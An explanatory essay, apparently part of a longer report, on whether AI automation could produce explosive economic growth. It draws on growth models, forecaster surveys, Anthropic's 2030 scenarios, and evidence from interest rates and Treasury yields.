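If the number of machines and buildings in the economy doubled while the workforce stayed the same, output would rise by only about 26%, assuming capital earns a third of income, because there would be nobody to operate the extra equipment. Output per unit of capital therefore falls as capital accumulates, until all investment goes to replacing what wears out. Growth then stops unless technology improves.

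If machines did all the work, doubling them would double output, and this brake would disappear. Each year the economy invests part of its output in new capital and loses some old capital to wear, so in the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Output per unit of capital is a year's output divided by the value of the capital stock, or roughly how many machines one machine can build in a year. With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, a ratio of one third gives growth of about 3% a year, which is no faster than now. A ratio of one gives 20%, and reaching 30% takes a ratio of 1.4. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce.

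We can calculate how cheap the machines must be from a version of the model in which both human and mechanical workers use equipment. The table assumes that equipment earns a third of income and that the capital stock starts at 2.5 times annual output, the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the United States. It shows how fast the economy could keep growing by accumulating machines once they greatly outnumber people, if technology did not improve.

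| Price of a machine worker, in years of a human worker's output | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 30% |

If a worker produces $150,000 a year, a machine that replaces that worker would have to cost about $37,000 for growth to reach 20%. Firms would start buying such machines long before the price fell that far, because on the same assumptions a machine pays for itself at any price below $750,000, or five years of the worker's output. Over a wide range of prices, then, businesses would replace people with machines but growth would hardly change.

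Depreciation matters just as much. Computers go out of date much faster than buildings. If capital lost 20% of its value each year instead of 5%, a ratio of one would give growth of only 5%.

The table also assumes that firms can use extra machine workers to get more out of their buildings and equipment. If each machine worker needed as much equipment as a person has now, the ratio couldn't exceed its present 0.4, and growth would stay below 5% even if machine workers were free. The ratio may well be higher, because machines can work at night, which would let the same factory run for more hours, and because much of today's capital is housing, which machines don't need. A more detailed approach uses input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviews the researcher Damon Binder, who uses these tables to estimate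 how fast an economy could copy itself if labour cost nothing. Such a calculation can show that an industrial explosion is possible, but not whether anyone would pay for one.

Growth speeds up further if the machines keep improving. If output per unit of capital starts at one and rises 3% a year, growth would go from 20% to about 29% in ten years. Trammell and Korinek find that the saving rate can't fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration unless people become much less willing to put off consumption as they get richer. Income would also move from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

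Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions. They also expect this automation to happen eventually, even without a breakthrough in AI. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work, at whatever price, rising wages will one day make it worth buying. At 2% annual wage growth, a machine that costs ten years of a person's output now will cost five years' worth in 35 years. However, if machines replaced people in building machines but not in producing what people consume, the capital stock could explode while the shortage of workers still held back consumption.

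### AI that does the research

The other loop runs through technology. The previous calculation of frozen AI's help with research used an equation in which technology gets harder to improve as it advances. A fuller version is:

g = θR^λA^(−β)

As before, g is TFP growth, A is the level of TFP, R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments must wait for others. Suppose AI does all the research but production still requires people. Capital, including computers, then grows in line with technology, and so does research effort. A 10% improvement in technology brings 10% more research effort, which speeds up growth by about 10 × λ percent, while the rising difficulty of new ideas slows it by about 10 × β percent. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than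 β.

Estimates of the ratio λ/β differ a great deal by field. Trammell and Korinek collect several:

| What researchers are improving | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| The whole economy | About 1/3 |
| The whole economy, allowing for a fall in the average researcher's ability | About 3/5 |
| AI software | Above 1 |
| Semiconductors | About 5, if other industries' research contributed nothing |

The second row matters for AI because a company can run many copies of its best model, whereas a growing human research workforce has to take in less able people. But both estimates for the whole economy are below one. With a ratio of a third, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in income per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1% a year, growth in income per person would rise from about 0.3% to 0.5% a year.

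The temporary effect could be much bigger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. A surge on that scale might fade if it stayed confined to research, but it could also produce machines able to replace people in production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

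Automating some of both activities creates a further loop, because better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and ξ the percentage by which research progress speeds up. If investment keeps capital in proportion to output, capital grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Growth then becomes explosive when:

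ξ / (1 − α) > β

When λ is one, a β of 3 fits recent US growth. With these values, if AI does all the research (ξ = 1) but capital still earns a third of income, the left-hand side is 1.5, well short of the threshold. Capital's share would have to exceed two thirds, or five sixths if AI did only half the research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one helps the others. For example, better AI software makes research on chips more productive, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers. Growth explodes if the technological loop between sectors and the economic loop through output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition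 in money. Each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. If it returned 90 cents and people reinvested all of it, the rounds would shrink and add up to about ten dollars, which is a level effect. If it returned $1.10, each round would be larger than the one before.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as automation advances fast enough.

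### Why the size of the feedback doesn't settle the timing

The condition for an explosion does not determine its date, so six years does not necessarily conflict with the low estimates for the whole economy. Suppose that each 1% rise in the level of technology raises its growth rate by ε percent. If technology initially grows at a rate g, its level in the model becomes infinite after 1/(ε × g) years. With ε at 0.5 and technology improving by 1% a year, about the recent pace of US TFP, that takes 200 years. AI software has been improving much faster. The computing needed for many AI tasks has roughly halved each year, equivalent to continuous growth of 69% a year. With the same ε, the explosion would take about three years.

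Most forecasts of very rapid change rely on this difference. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. It concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough to make progress accelerate. The first systems able to automate AI development could then lead to much better ones within months, even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

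Extra thinking may not be enough, though. AI researchers learn by running experiments, and if a hundred times as many shared the same chips, each would have a hundredth of the computing power. If large training runs are essential, their length also limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Trammell and Korinek add that AI may need data from real economic activity, such as records of how people do their jobs. The useful output of AI researchers, however many there were, would then depend on how fast the rest of the economy produced that data. But they also suggest that AI research could suffer less from duplication than human research does, since a company can build one large, closely connected system instead of employing thousands of separate people.

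A lack of profit from research could also limit growth. An inventor earns money from a new process until somebody finds a better one, and if that happened every few weeks, few investors would pay for the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, includes a model in which partly automating research reduces growth. The profit problem is weaker if AI makes research very cheap, because a short period of profit would then cover the cost, and it doesn't apply to government-funded research.

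Even a software explosion might not raise economic growth right away, because people or machines would still have to build what the AI designs, such as a better factory.

### Two models with very different answers

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu review these mechanisms in standard growth models and find that the models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. An AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one, and because more AI workers and machines also produce more ideas, doubling both can more than double output. They point out that bottlenecks don't rule out a large one-time gain, which could bring very fast growth if automation happened quickly. They still consider explosive growth far from certain.

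Later work has estimated growth before full automation. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investors choose how much to spend on chips and AI development, and the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do 50 to 70%.

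The researchers were surprised by how fast the model grew and tried to slow its growth by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much work AI can ever take over, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. Even with all three assumptions, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak in the 20th century, and became explosive near full automation.

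Jones and Tonetti's historical model of automation gives very different results when they project it into the future. In the projection, new ideas improve machines, and machines take over tasks in research as well as production, so automation and invention speed each other up. They compare two scenarios. In one, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the rate they estimate for US private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

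| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | Just over 2% | Nearly 10% |
| Later path | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income just before 2060 |

If historical patterns continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but extremely slowly. Whether people always remain essential to some tasks makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. It matters in the computing case, where income becomes infinite only if machines take over every task.

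That last step matters so much because the tasks machines can't do are weak links that limit total output. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited output of the tasks that earn 95% of income would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then fall towards the rate at which people improve at the tasks that earn the other 5%, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines could do those tasks too, output would depend only on capital.

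Part of the gap between GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model comes from the elasticity, which is equivalent to about 0.6 in GATE's default setting. Under the weak-links formula, unlimited output of tasks that earn 30% of income would add about 73% to total output at 0.6, compared with 17% at 0.3. But Potlogea and Ho found that making the bottlenecks much tighter usually didn't prevent large accelerations. The more important difference is that the speed of automation in GATE depends on how much computing investors buy, and AI can take over many kinds of work within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's model uses a pace estimated from decades in which each new machine did a narrow range of jobs.

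Neither model fits recent experience well. In GATE's default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because the reward for automating work earlier is so large. Actual investment was a tiny fraction of that. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference and consider the model's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they argue that its results should still make people less confident that explosive growth is impossible. Jones and Tonetti's computing case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so if such a jump does come, their dates are several years too early. Their slower case fits the data so far, as would almost any model in which AI's main effects come later.

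### AI as a tool and as an autonomous worker

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, isolates the effect of letting AI replace people by comparing two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people produce goods and do research but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can copy them as needed.

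Sytsma ran the comparison many times with different assumptions, such as how much computing power one AI worker needs. Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, but the median gap was only 2.6 points because a minority of runs with extremely fast growth raised the average. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because the AI workers were inefficient and short of computing power.

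By 2045, Agent World's economy was three to four times as large on average. A steady 3.8-point gap would compound to only about 2.1 times in twenty years, and the median gap would compound to 1.7. The extreme runs again account for much of the difference.

Agent World's average growth of 4 to 6% a year would be a clear break from the US trend but far from explosive. The biggest gains came when AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, which gave Agent World an advantage of 25 points or more by 2045. This fits the theory that growth changes fundamentally only once people no longer limit it. Tool World grew only 0.2 points a year faster than the baseline.

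The size of the gap depends heavily on how the study defines the two worlds. Tool World assumes that the number of people limits research. Agent World assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe, and it leaves out the costs of the transition. Sytsma presents the two as bounds on the possible outcomes, and a real economy would probably mix them.

### Limits that could hold growth down

Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* objects that the explosive models depend on a knife-edge condition, because growth eventually falls if doubling all capital even slightly less than doubles output. This is correct for the very long run, but the fall can be slow. Suppose output rises by 0.95% for each 1% rise in capital, technology stays constant, and the ratio of output to capital starts at one. With the same saving and depreciation as before, growth falls from 19%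 to about 15% over twenty years, and the economy still becomes more than 20 times as large.

Natural resources are one reason doubling all capital might not double output, since nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5% of income and that their share isn't clearly rising. In their model with a resource share of 5%, growth eventually settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, instead of 1.5 times as it does now, so 1% progress would support 20% growth. But if full automation left output per unit of capital at today's 0.4, growth would take about 58 years to reach even 10%. Cheap machine workers would shorten that time considerably.

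Energy is a more distant limit. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output at 20% a year, it would match that amount in about 47 years. Practical obstacles come much earlier, because power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build. Economy-wide averages also hide these obstacles, since a resource that costs little today can become a bottleneck if demand for it rises faster than supply.

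**Regulation** could delay automation by keeping people in jobs that machines could do, or by slowing construction. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main uncertainties. One reply is that restrictions would have to cover nearly the whole world to work for long. Suppose countries that produce a tenth of world output allowed full automation and grew by 20% a year, while the rest grew by 3%. World growth would pass 10% in about 12 years, because the fast-growing countries would make up a larger share of world output. But those countries would need materials and customers, which the others could refuse to supply, and even a 12-year delay would be long enough to decide many bets and forecasts.

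People may also prefer humans to provide some services, such as childcare, sport or religious ceremonies. Erdil and Besiroglu note that such objections, like those based on physical limits, rarely come with numbers. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether such a limit would cap growth at 5% or 50%.

The objection most relevant to the next decade comes from Moll and Imas, who expect AI to affect growth with long and unpredictable lags. They believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies and would already be massive. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Imas probably isn't underrating AI because he is unfamiliar with it, since Patel introduces him as Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, though the article gives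 the two economists' personal views.

After 15 years of 4.5% annual growth, an economy would be 44% larger than if it had grown at 2%. That is close to the generous estimate of how much late-2026 models could enlarge the US economy without further improvement. At 10% growth, it would be 3.1 times as large as at 2%, which is more than the 2.7-fold gain from automating all cognitive work. Double-digit growth for that long would therefore take a large advance in physical automation or a sustained acceleration of research, and probably both.

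The main reply is that adoption lags may be shorter than in the past if AI can plan factories, retrain staff and write the software firms need to adopt it. These tasks are partly cognitive, so AI should speed them up. Construction, equipment deliveries and regulatory approval are harder to speed up, so the lags could shrink a lot and still prevent double-digit growth before the late 2030s.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

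The fastest growth scenarios need AI to speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which they did not do a year earlier. It predicts that they will take over most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. It describes the evidence that this could set off an intelligence explosion as preliminary.

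The share of code that AI writes is an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. If writing code took up 30% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to zero, the researcher would finish projects about 1.4 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the researcher was mainly held up waiting for chips to become free.

AI could also be contributing a lot without any visible acceleration. If each advance in AI is harder than the last, steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI may now supply part of the increase. Jones similarly argues that past inventions kept US growth at 2% without raising it.

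A contribution of this kind falls well short of the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, which would require each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the next improvement gets harder. A useful test would compare progress across several generations of models after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. If AI research is close to an explosion, the time between equally large advances should shorten even when those inputs grow no faster than before.

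## Forecasts of AI-driven growth and why they differ

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compiled forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Most economists expected AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders expected between 3 and 30. Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 points is at the bottom of the economists' range. Among the insiders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by O'Neill and colleagues, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

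Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". By economics he meant AI's current impact, the speed of adoption, and how well AI's output substitutes for human work. If he is right, economists who expected the same AI as the insiders would also expect roughly the same growth.

### A survey that separates AI from economics

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this claim in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast US growth given everything they believed. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

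- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth.

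| Group | 2025–29, own view | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, own view | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They themselves forecast growth of 2.5%, which is still higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%.

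The forecasts for 2045–49 test Cunningham's claim much better than those for 2025–29, which are a weak test because AI in the rapid scenario might not reach its full abilities until the end of 2030. By 2045–49, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. The median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1 to 7%, whereas the growth models that Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed generally predict explosive growth under such conditions, so a substantial part of the disagreement is about economics. Economists who explained their forecasts most often cited slow adoption, and also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

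GDP growth understates how much change these economists expect, because they also think many people would stop working. Under rapid progress, their median forecast is that 55% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. In that scenario, they expect labour productivity to grow by 4% a year in 2045–49, which is faster than in any of the postwar periods compared earlier but far short of explosive growth.

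Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 79% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, 16% from disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

The 0.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. They think rapid progress would add about one point to growth, so their disagreement about its likelihood changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points. The standard deviation of all the forecasts is 1.5 points, so this disagreement accounts for (0.1/1.5)², or less than half a percent, of the variance. If they had thought rapid progress would add 20 points, the same disagreement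 would have mattered a great deal.

AI professionals and economists gave almost the same combined probability of moderate or rapid AI progress (62% and 61%), but the AI professionals expected much faster growth in the 2040s if progress was rapid. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than these respondents did, but its economic forecasts were very similar.

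The survey probably misses the people with the most extreme views. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, and some of them may have relied too heavily on the historical growth figures displayed beside the questions. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two people who both assume rapid progress until then can still disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2045. That disagreement could explain some of the gap between 3.5% and 30%.

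### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic working paper mentioned earlier, make the sources of disagreement explicit. They put three sets of assumptions into one model, without saying how likely each is. In the model, AI's effect on TFP roughly follows Hulten's rule:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × productivity gain where it is used

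The last term is in natural logarithms. In the extreme scenario, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 is about 14%, and the exact solution is 13.4%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
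| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The main assumption behind each result is the share of the economy's work that involves AI at the start of 2030. Multiplying the first two rows gives shares of 4%, 12% and 30%, compared with an estimated 1.4% in mid-2026. GDP rises by more than TFP because automated work needs more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

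The product of the first three assumptions is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The range of tasks contributes a factor of 2.5, adoption 3 and the gain per use about 2.7. Cunningham treats adoption as an economic assumption, so even these scenarios differ in more than their assumptions about AI. They all use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so they leave out one of the reasons why the GATE model and Jones and Tonetti's simulations disagree. They also exclude advances in robotics and most of the feedback from AI research, so growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario.

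For comparison with the survey, Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios work out to average growth of about 2.3%, 3.7% and 7.9% a year over 2025–29. The surveyed economists expect 2.5%, which is close to the modest scenario. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 3.3%, which is below the substantial scenario. Yet the survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which AI can affect about 80% of cognitive work but no physical work.

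Much of this difference comes from adoption. If progress is rapid, economists expect the share of work hours assisted by generative AI to rise about sevenfold between 2024 and 2030. In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises about 21-fold in three and a half years.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected AI to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put these answers into the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, which implies average growth of about 3.7% over 2025–29. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the answer was 2.4%. The two surveys questioned different people several months apart, but the gap suggests that people can expect a lot from AI without expecting the growth that a standard model would predict from their answers.

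### The argument from interest rates

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. A simple version of the theory, ignoring uncertainty about growth, is:

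real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish find that, across countries, real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. It remains unclear which is right. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still explaining why real rates didn't reflect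 Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a high probability of transformative AI than against a low one. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that money hardly matters before a 30-year bond matures. The bond's payment is worth nothing to them in either case, so its price is multiplied by 1 − p. Its annual yield therefore rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

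| Probability within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Many other things can move long-term interest rates by 0.4 points, so low rates are compatible with a 10% chance of transformative AI. Low rates are much harder to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that the chance is 50% or more.

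*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US Treasury yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries and corporate bonds also fell. In the paper's simple economic model, this means that the average release led investors to expect slower growth, to consider both extinction and extreme abundance less likely, or some of each. The model can't separate extinction from abundance.

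One weakness of the study is that the releases often came close together. Three were in December 2024, so a single fall in yields could count towards several releases.

Others doubt that good news about AI should raise yields. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances, making Treasuries more valuable and lowering their yields. That could explain part of the fall, but it doesn't directly explain why corporate yields fell too.

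There are also objections to the theory:

- **Uncertainty.** Andrews and Farboodi note that people may save more if AI makes their future income much less certain, even if they expect to be richer on average. However, they find that changes in uncertainty about growth don't explain the fall in yields.
- **The kind of growth.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI is expected to bring new medicines rather than more of today's goods, people might save in order to afford them.
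- **Other causes of high rates.** Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a policymaker who expects AI to raise rates partly because companies will borrow to invest in it. Rates could therefore rise during a data-centre boom even if nobody expected explosive growth.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the original argument with a model in which households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. This competition could push up interest rates well before any breakthrough.

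Low interest rates are moderate evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. They don't help test Cunningham's claim, because rates would be low whether investors doubted that very capable AI was coming or doubted that it would raise growth much.

### Observations that would separate the camps

Slow growth over the next few years wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it could mean either that AI had stopped improving or that firms were slow to use it. A test has to compare growth with what AI can do. If AI reached the survey's rapid scenario by 2030 and growth stayed near 3% through the 2030s, the economists would be right about how AI affects growth.

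The table compares the economists' median forecasts with Anthropic's extreme scenario. Growth rates are averages for 2025–29, and the other figures are for 2030.

| | Economists, own view | Economists, rapid AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| Change in labour's share of income | −1 point | −3 points | −15 points |

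Some of the evidence will be available well before 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 7.5% a year on average between mid-2026 and the start of 2029. If growth is still below 5% in 2028, that scenario is almost certainly wrong, at least about timing. AI adoption should distinguish between the scenarios sooner. Korinek and colleagues' assumed adoption curves imply that AI will be involved in about 2%, 4% or 7.5% of the economy's work by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario. These shares are hard to measure, though, and the 2026 starting point is based partly on how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude.

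AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests three other things to watch:

- **Adoption in regulated industries.** If hospitals start using AI as quickly as technology and finance companies do, regulation and liability are weaker barriers than the sceptics think.
- **Research output.** Explosive growth becomes more likely if discoveries start to increase with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026, US patents per researcher showed no obvious change.
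- **Wages.** AI Frontiers argues that falling pay for copywriters, with steady pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople, would support Acemoglu's view that AI can automate only easy tasks.

The wage test is less useful than the other two. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other occupations, including the skilled trades, is 34% higher. Falling pay for office workers and rising pay for electricians could therefore accompany either slow growth or growth of 15%. The number of cognitive occupations affected would be more informative, as would whether total output was accelerating at the same time.
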